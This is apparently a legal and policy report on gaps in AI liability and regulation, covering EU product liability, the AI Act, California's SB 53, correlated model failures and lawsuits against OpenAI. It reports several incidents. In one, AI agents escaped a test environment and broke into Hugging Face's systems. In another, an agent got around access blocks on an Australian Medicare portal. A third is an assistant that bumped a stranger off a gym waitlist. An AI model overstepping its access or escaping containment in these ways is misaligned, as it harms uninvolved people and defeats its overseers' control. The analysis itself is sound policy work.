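A company cannot claim for its own losses either. If an AI agent deletes an online shop's customer database, the shop has to rely on its contract with the vendor or developer, which may limit what it can recover. But a company can sometimes take over a person's claim. For example, a health insurer that paid for the Hamburg man's treatment could claim those costs.

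### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

Germany has since passed its law and, according to Januschewsky, promulgated it on 27 October. The law applies from 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria had published only a ministry draft by 4 December. In Sweden, the responsible parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

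These delays matter because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant in a country that hasn't yet implemented it may still have to argue over whether software is a product.

The national laws implementing the directive may also differ more than EU legislators intended. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". The looser wording would help people who can't inspect a model, but it may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

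### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI under national laws that require proof of fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the directive would have given claimants access to documentation on high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

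That directive could have helped the rejected applicant, whose harm falls outside product liability but may be covered by national law. It would have helped the man with the tax penalty less, because national law would still have decided whether he could recover a purely financial loss.

The European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn proposal in October 2026. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer addresses only part of the complaint, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision.

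Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) raises a concern that recent incidents have also drawn attention to, which is harm caused before a product is on sale. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI. Under the product liability directive, a developer has a complete defence if it never placed the model on the EU market or put it into service there. If an agent escapes from a test in California and damages a European's computer, the owner may therefore have no claim under the directive.

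## Harms and actors that no sectoral rule reaches

The EU's product liability directive, medical device law, bank guidance and anti-discrimination law do not cover the damage when an AI agent escapes while its developer is testing it. Many other harms are uncovered for more ordinary reasons, because a rule can fail any part of the four-part test.

### Four ways a rule can fail

A plain chatbot does not trigger medical device law when a patient asks it about chest pain, and the same thing happens with rules in other sectors. Suppose a man asks the chatbot whether to put his retirement savings into his employer's shares, follows its advice and loses $150,000. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those in the business of advising others on securities for compensation, but the developer will argue that its business is selling access to a chatbot. Product liability probably won't help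 the man either, because he has lost only money.

In other cases a rule applies, but not to the company that could fix the problem. Suppose a community bank buys lending software from a vendor, and the vendor rents a general-purpose model through a cloud company. The developer updates the model, which then starts to misread farmers' incomes. Examiners can question the bank, the bank can complain to the vendor, and the vendor can complain to the cloud company, but only the cloud company has a contract with the developer. The bank still has to obey lending law, but it can't repair the model, so all it can do is stop using the software.

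A third kind of failure is the lack of a workable standard. Suppose a state requires companion apps to respond safely to teenagers in crisis, and 200 vendors build such apps on one model, each with its own system prompt. The developer offers three versions of the model. Testing each prompt on each version with 3,000 simulated conversations would take 1.8 million conversations in total, and each new version would add 600,000. The state could test only the combinations in use, which would take fewer conversations, but the results would be out of date whenever a vendor rewrote its prompt or the developer updated the model.

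Finally, a breach may have no consequence. A bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money without validating the agent doesn't violate federal model risk guidance, because the agencies excluded such tools, and the guidance isn't enforceable anyway. Where a binding law exists, the agency may choose not to enforce it. If a model ranks a woman too low, she can't expect the EEOC to bring a disparate impact case for her, though she can still sue. Non-enforcement is easier to reverse than the other failures, since a new administration can resume enforcement without a new statute.

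### Harms that belong to no sector

Developers run their most capable models internally before they sell them, when there is no customer, patient or borrower to trigger a sectoral rule. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that groups of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments. There can be a good reason for this, because testers can't measure what a model is able to do if it refuses to try. But the test environment then has to provide the protection that the safeguards normally would.

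When AI agents act across several organisations, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for the harm they cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not explicitly approved the method, and the other customer had no relationship with the user or the assistant's vendor. Losing a place in a gym class is trivial, but an assistant could do the same to a waiting list for housing or surgery. The person who lost their place would have to work out whether to blame the user, the vendor, the developer or the organisation that kept the list.

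A dangerous capability may injure nobody until someone misuses it. Discrimination law and product liability generally apply only after someone has been harmed, and medical device law covers only products with a medical purpose. In 2025 the campaign group PauseAI turned to Australian criminal law instead. It accused OpenAI of recklessly "aiding" potential crime by releasing a product despite a substantial risk of misuse, according to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk*. The theory is weak as long as no crime has followed, because under Australia's Criminal Code a person is guilty of aiding an offence only if someone else commits it. The Code also generally requires the helper to intend to help, so recklessness would not normally be enough.

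Openly released weights make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model, an anonymous user removes its safeguards and uploads the altered copy, and a third person uses that copy to defraud pensioners. The fraudster is liable, but both the fraudster and the person who altered the model may be impossible to find. The developer is easy to find but will argue that others caused the harm. It also can't recall the model the way a carmaker recalls a car, because it doesn't know who has copies and can't delete them. The same release may still make compliance easier for banks and hospitals, because they can inspect a fixed version and keep it.

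### Correlated failure

Some harms appear only when many organisations use the same model. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the tools make independent errors, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use one model with similar prompts, it may make the same mistake each time, and the chance can approach one in ten.

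Whether ten employers use independent screening tools or one shared model, each tool's average error rate is 10%, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records. A qualified applicant who applies to all ten can expect about one wrongful rejection if the tools are independent. With a fully shared model, one qualified applicant in ten is wrongly rejected by every employer and the rest by none. Tools that share only some of their errors can do much of the same damage. If every tool misreads a feature that 5% of qualified applicants have, at least one in 20 will get no interviews, however independent the remaining errors are.

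When every hiring tool wrongly rejects the same applicants, disparate impact law applies only if the errors fall more heavily on a protected group. These applicants may have nothing in common except an unusual career path or a résumé layout that the model parses badly. Even if they share a protected characteristic, each has to prove a case against one employer at a time or show that a common vendor acted as the employers' agent.

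Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. This can happen because an employer that evaluates candidates independently may find a good one whom another employer missed.

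Using different models may not restore much independence. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, and the study didn't measure how many real applicants are rejected by every employer. Still, its results make it unsafe to assume that models from different vendors judge applicants independently.

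Sharing a model isn't always worse for applicants. In a theoretical study, *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that a shared algorithm can match more applicants with their first choice and reduces the advantage of those who can apply to many places. The harm depends on how often the shared model is wrong and whether a rejected applicant has other options.

Bank supervisors have a similar concern. If 40 banks use the same model and it underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, each bank's exposure may look manageable even as restaurants as a whole borrow too much. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few technology providers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. Anand and colleagues reported in October that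 supervisors expect to scrutinise banks' dependence on outside technology providers more closely. The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing for better recovery plans.

A recovery plan helps if a shared provider goes offline, but it helps less if a shared model keeps working and gives every bank the same bad estimate. Even the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which comes closest to regulating banks' reliance on the same few providers, would do little about such shared errors.

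### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what was meant to be an isolated environment. City & State PA (2026) reports that the models found a way onto the internet and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California's complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

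The other incident involved a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database records that an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got around repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The database dates the breach to 18 June, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also places it in June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 July. The portal held aggregate data about health spending. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal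 the breach.

None of the four kinds of instrument fits either incident well.

| Instrument | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not offering a medical product | The files concerned health spending, but the agent diagnosed and treated nobody |
| Bank model risk guidance | No bank was relying on the models | No bank was relying on the agent |
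| Anti-discrimination law | The agents made no decisions about jobs, loans or housing | The agent made no such decisions either |
| Product liability | OpenAI was testing the models, and the known harm was to a company's systems | There was no known injury, and the breach affected a government system |

Product liability comes closest to covering these harms, because a bystander can sue over a defective product without having bought it. If a commercially available AI agent destroyed a stranger's computer, the stranger might have a claim. But American courts generally don't apply strict liability to purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Strict liability would also be hard to apply to an experimental model that the developer had not yet sold.

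Laws against hacking look more promising, but they were written with human intruders in mind. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australian criminal and privacy laws may apply when AI is involved. The basic offence of accessing restricted data in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intentional access. A model is not a person who can commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI, or the company itself, had the necessary intent. Privacy law is a poor fit for the Medicare breach if the agent saw no personal information.

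Australia could still impose duties on its own agencies. After the incident, the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government entities, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The direction may make another breach less likely, but it binds the entities that could be breached, not the developer.

Even a law about advanced models did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but the state considered the attack to be below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked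 the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general therefore turned to general laws. In August, 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, as quoted by City & State PA, they suggested that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

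California, which began its own investigation after the attack, sued on 16 November. It makes two legal claims, neither of which depends on what a model is for:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies.
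- A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The state alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The nuisance claim is more interesting for general-purpose models because it does not require a sale, a customer or a deceptive statement, so it can apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. A court can also order a company to end a nuisance before it causes more damage, whereas product liability mostly compensates for past injuries. California wants an injunction and civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue.

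Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that the risk of a future attack is much less definite than lead on the walls of existing houses. The state will presumably answer that the attacks have already begun. Its complaint lists other targets, including "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Medicare portal, the description is stronger than the Australian accounts support.

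The dispute over foreseeability will probably depend on what OpenAI knew. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Evidence about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) notes testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use prompts to restrain them. But normal precautions can still be inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners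 responsible for not equipping their tugs with radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible safeguard.

California's suit satisfies most of the four-part test. The claims cover the conduct and name a responsible company, and a court can order changes and impose penalties. The standard is the weak part, because neither law specifies how a developer must isolate a test or how many people must monitor it. A judge would have to decide both after hearing experts. An order would also bind only OpenAI.

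Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers a wider range of incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks for a court order rather than damages. Unlike the attorney general, private parties can sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property, a requirement in place since 2004. California's Supreme Court relaxed this somewhat in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff time to counter the practice, so the suit has some chance. But the nonprofits will have to prove such a loss and connect it to each developer.

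### The Federal Trade Commission's general power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most of the economy, under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The main exceptions include banks and many nonprofits. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

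1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

This definition mentions no technology or intended use. It also allows the FTC to act before a likely injury happens. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use its unfairness power against a hotel company whose poor computer security had exposed customers' data.

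The FTC could plausibly extend that case to a developer's failure to contain an AI agent. People whose data is on a platform such as Hugging Face can't avoid an attack from a test they have never heard of. The FTC would weigh the benefits of testing without proper containment, which are smaller than the benefits of testing in general. Substantial consumer injury would be harder to prove, especially if the agents took nothing from ordinary users. A case over the Medicare breach looks weak because no personal information is known to have been exposed and the victim was a foreign government.

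*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both companies. Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a formal demand for documents that ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to compel executives to answer questions. The FTC can therefore seek a developer's internal records even if no hospital, bank or employer was involved, a power that sectoral regulators mostly lack. An investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

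The FTC's remedies are narrower than its jurisdiction. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of obtaining refunds for consumers directly from a court. It can order a company to change its practices and seek fines if the company disobeys, but the order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to keep AI agents "under adequate control" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify measures such as network isolation and continuous human monitoring, and update them as models changed.

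### The argument that these gaps are acceptable

Some gaps are deliberate. Legislators tied device law to intended use partly so that it would not cover medical encyclopaedias and kitchen thermometers. Courts keep most financial losses out of product liability because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from thousands of people only indirectly connected to it. The banking agencies chose to exclude generative AI from their guidance. On this view, not every exclusion is a problem that needs a new rule, since some protect useful activities from duties that nobody could sensibly perform.

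General law also covers some of what sectoral rules leave out. The California Attorney General has issued advisories reminding businesses that develop, sell or use AI that they must comply with existing state law. Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges both product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state has also opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a role in the Florida State University shooting (ConsumerAffairs, *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues*, 2026). Companies that buy access to a model can negotiate contracts with their suppliers. People with no contract can sue for negligence, which covers careless testing as well as careless products.

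This is a good argument about break-ins, because Hugging Face has lawyers, knows who attacked it, and can point to specific failures of containment. But it might struggle to recover purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover income they lost when a gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face's position is better because the agents entered its own systems, but its customers would face this problem if they lost only income.

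The argument is weaker for disasters, because plaintiffs can't recover more than a developer and its insurers can pay. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that couldn't pay for the worst outcome has less financial reason to prevent it than the size of the harm would justify.

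General law is weakest for correlated failure. If ten employers reject an applicant because of one model's mistake, she may have no fraud, crime or broken contract to complain about. Each employer can show that its tool is right 90% of the time, which may be better than its recruiters managed before. To prove negligence, she would have to show that someone owed her a duty to consider what the other nine were using, and no such duty is well established.

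## Extending sectoral rules or regulating the model itself

General law fills some of the gaps in sectoral law, mostly for victims who have good lawyers and can show a loss. People who want to close the remaining gaps disagree about how to do it. Some would enforce existing laws, some would extend sectoral rules to developers, and others would regulate the model itself, regardless of how it is used.

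### Enforcing the laws already on the books

In April 2023 the CFPB, the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division said in a joint statement that their existing powers applied to automated systems as they did to any other practice. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that existing laws had no exemption for AI. An advantage of this approach is that legislators do not have to define AI. A lender that must give accurate reasons for refusing a loan has that duty whatever software it uses.

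The British government took a similar approach in a white paper a month earlier. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors without a new statute. By February 2024 the government had accepted that this might not work for the most capable general-purpose models, partly because the organisations that deploy them may be badly placed to find or reduce the risks. The new government elected that July said it wanted legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models.

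In the United States, the most powerful current advocate of relying on existing agencies is President Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the FTC. House Speaker Mike Johnson is cautious for a different reason. He told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

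Duball reports a class action that uses existing law against an AI developer, accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud statute in the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. That uncertainty makes it hard for a company to work out what it must do.

A bigger problem with the argument that existing law suffices "if enforced" is that it depends on agencies whose priorities change with each administration. Within three years of the joint statement, the CFPB had proposed to drop disparate impact from its lending rules, and the EEOC later moved to withdraw its hiring guidelines. Neither change needed an Act of Congress.

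### Extending sectoral duties to the developer

Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of medical AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the British government to bring major AI and cloud companies under a regime for suppliers that banks depend on. That regime resembles the EU's DORA. Both proposals would keep the sectoral regulator but extend its oversight to companies further up the supply chain.

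A sectoral statute could require the developer to supply information about the model, announce changes in advance, and accept audits. The vendor of the heart-attack application would then learn of an update before it happened. The FDA could demand the developer's test records, whereas now it can only propose a voluntary master file. It could also ask specifically about chest pain, which a general model regulator might never think to do. Wang and colleagues' complaint that rules on the model are broad but shallow is a good argument for this approach.

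The difficulty is deciding when the duties start. If any medical use of the model triggers them, a developer could owe duties because of a customer it has never heard of. If they apply only when the developer agrees to medical use, it can avoid them by prohibiting that use in its terms. A reasonable compromise would be to start the duties when a vendor notifies the developer of a regulated use, and to ban the developer from refusing service merely to avoid them. That ban would be contentious, since it forces a company to deal with customers it may not want.

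Duplication is also a problem. If four sectoral regulators in each of ten countries wanted a file on each of six model versions a year, they would receive 240 files. Much of their content would be the same.

### Placing duties on the model

The European Commission says in *AI Act* that existing legislation offers some protection but not enough for the specific challenges of AI. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote Senate Bill 1047 and its successor, Senate Bill 53, wants to impose safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan share his concern but would regulate the companies instead of the models.

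The best argument for regulating the model itself is that some faults are present in every use, and only the developer can find them before release or repair them afterwards. If a model deceives its testers or helps with weapons, no sectoral regulator is clearly in charge. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI says regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

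### Where harm starts and who can see it

Regulating use makes most sense if harm arises only in use. That is nearly true of lending and hiring, where a biased model can't reject applicants until someone uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and thieves could steal a model's weights before its developer has any customers. Even where harm does arise in use, the developer may be able to prevent it at the lowest cost.

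Sectoral regulation also assumes that regulators can learn what they need from the deployer or the vendor. Suppose 200 vendors build health applications on one model, and each application handles 5,000 conversations a month. An update to the model then causes a dangerous answer in one of every 50,000 conversations. That is about 20 dangerous answers a month in total, but about 180 vendors will have none, and probably only one will have more than one. A regulator that inspects vendors individually will find a few isolated mishaps, while one that receives all 20 reports may notice that they began on the day of the update.

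Duties on developers assume that a developer can foresee how people will use its model, but it can foresee only broad categories of use. The developer of a popular chatbot can expect people to ask about their health, and it can test for false reassurance across many ordinary prompts, but it can't foresee that a particular vendor will tell the model never to alarm a customer. The law can therefore fairly require a developer to test common uses and disclose the results, but not to guarantee that the model is safe in every application.

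Both kinds of regulator are short of staff or powers. The FDA's quality rules exempt makers of components, and American bank supervisors have only an arguable way to get a developer's records. The European Commission's AI Office has ample powers over developers, but Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. National authorities, which do much of the work of enforcing the AI Act on particular uses, have been slow to organise. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

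Regulating the model itself at least uses scarce experts efficiently. One competent team can evaluate a model once, whereas under sectoral rules dozens of agencies would have to compete for the same people.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

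- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office and national authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below the threshold of 10^25 training operations, if it is as capable as the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of training computation, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

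For a model with systemic risk, *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties apply whether or not the model affects a particular patient, borrower or job applicant, and they cover risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.

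However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore debatable how far the duties apply to an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model. The Commission narrows the gap by treating some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when a developer relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells. A test run only for safety is still hard to fit into this category. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog.

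The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Rules adopted in July cover how the European Commission evaluates a model, including access through the model's programming interface (Sorainen, 2026). But the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and there was no sign of a fine by early December.

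A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed but Meta did not. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. Under the Commission's text of Article 101, a provider can be fined only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

### When a user changes a system's purpose

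The Act has a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. These duties depend on how a system is used. To address the problem of intended use, *Article 25*, as the European Commission publishes it with the July amendments, provides that anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks and document it.

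The employer can't do this without the chatbot's developer, so the amended article requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This is close to what supporters of extended sectoral rules want. But a provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so, as in medical device law, a company can limit its duties through its own wording.

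A different paragraph of the Act covers a vendor that builds a hiring product on a developer's model. The two must agree in writing what information, access and help the vendor will get. Open-source suppliers are exempt, but not if they supply general-purpose models. The vendor therefore has a stronger legal position than an employer that uses a chatbot on its own initiative, although the Act leaves the details to negotiation, which the developer will usually dominate.

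These duties on particular uses have also been delayed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley. The duties for hiring and credit systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. For the next year, then, if a model is used to rank job applicants, the AI Office can fine its developer over the model's documentation, but the Act's detailed rules for the ranking itself will not yet apply.

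### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 applies to fewer models. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades control.

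The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so it covers models that have not been sold. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers.

| | EU, all general-purpose models | EU, systemic risk | Senate Bill 53 |
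|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^23 operations, as a rule of thumb | 10^25, or designation | 10^26 |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incidents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation |
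| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The same | In force since January 2026 |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. A single California penalty would hardly affect such a company, though an attorney general could allege many violations.

Compliance with California's Senate Bill 53 is easier to check than compliance with a general duty of care, since anyone can compare what a developer did with the framework it published. But the developer writes that framework. A breach is easier to prove when the framework promises 1,000 hours of adversarial testing than when it promises "appropriate" testing, so developers have some incentive to be vague. Senate Bill 53 and the EU AI Act also both rely on training compute, which misses models that become dangerous through better methods or cleverer use. The European Commission can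 correct this by designating a model as a systemic risk, but California's attorney general has no equivalent power.

### What model-level laws leave out

Neither law compensates victims. Fines under the AI Act go into public funds, and under Senate Bill 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties. For compensation, the man in Hamburg with the damaged heart would still have to sue under the product liability directive, and the rejected job applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

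They also barely cover a model's accuracy in a given job. A developer must tell vendors such details as the format and maximum size of inputs and the type and origin of the training data, according to the part of the Act's annex that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The developer must keep this information up to date. But the Act sets no acceptable rate of false reassurance about chest pain or margin of error for default estimates. It could hardly do so for a model with thousands of uses. It also doesn't expressly entitle a vendor to advance notice of an update or continued access to the old version.

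Even the rules for high-risk uses have gaps. The credit category covers the creditworthiness of individuals, so a model that estimates the default risk of an incorporated small business would normally fall outside it.

### Connecting the two layers

Each kind of rule lacks something the other has, so the regulators would need to share information, and documentation is the easiest kind to share. A developer could write one technical file for a model regulator, which would pass the relevant parts to medical, banking and employment authorities under confidentiality rules. The vendor would then add evidence about its own prompts, users and error rates. The FDA would still decide whether the heart-attack application was safe enough, but it would no longer depend on the developer's willingness to share facts about the model.

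Contracts can cover matters a regulator doesn't need to see, such as notice of updates and version pinning. But small vendors have little bargaining power, and any template contract terms from the AI Office would be voluntary. Requiring developers to give notice of updates for regulated uses would take little effort, since they could send everyone the same message, and it would solve much of the problem of models changing overnight.

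Incident reports would have to go in the opposite direction, from sectoral regulators to the regulator of models. In the example of the 200 health applications, each vendor would report a dangerous answer to its medical regulator, which would forward the report with the model version. The regulator of models could then compare the 20 cases and ask the developer what it had changed. The EU has separate reporting duties for medical devices and for models with systemic risk, but a serious error in one medical application may not look like a systemic risk to anyone.

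The EU has built one direct link between model developers and the companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these companies can complain if a developer breaches its duties, for example by withholding required information. The complaints are confidential but not anonymous. A vendor whose whole business depends on one developer may hesitate to complain. It may also have little to complain about if the model has only got worse at cardiology, because that is not in itself a breach.

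American law has no comparable link. Colorado's requirement that developers document their systems for deployers ended before it took effect, and California's Senate Bill 53 mainly requires developers to give information to the public and the state, not to the vendor of a medical application.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

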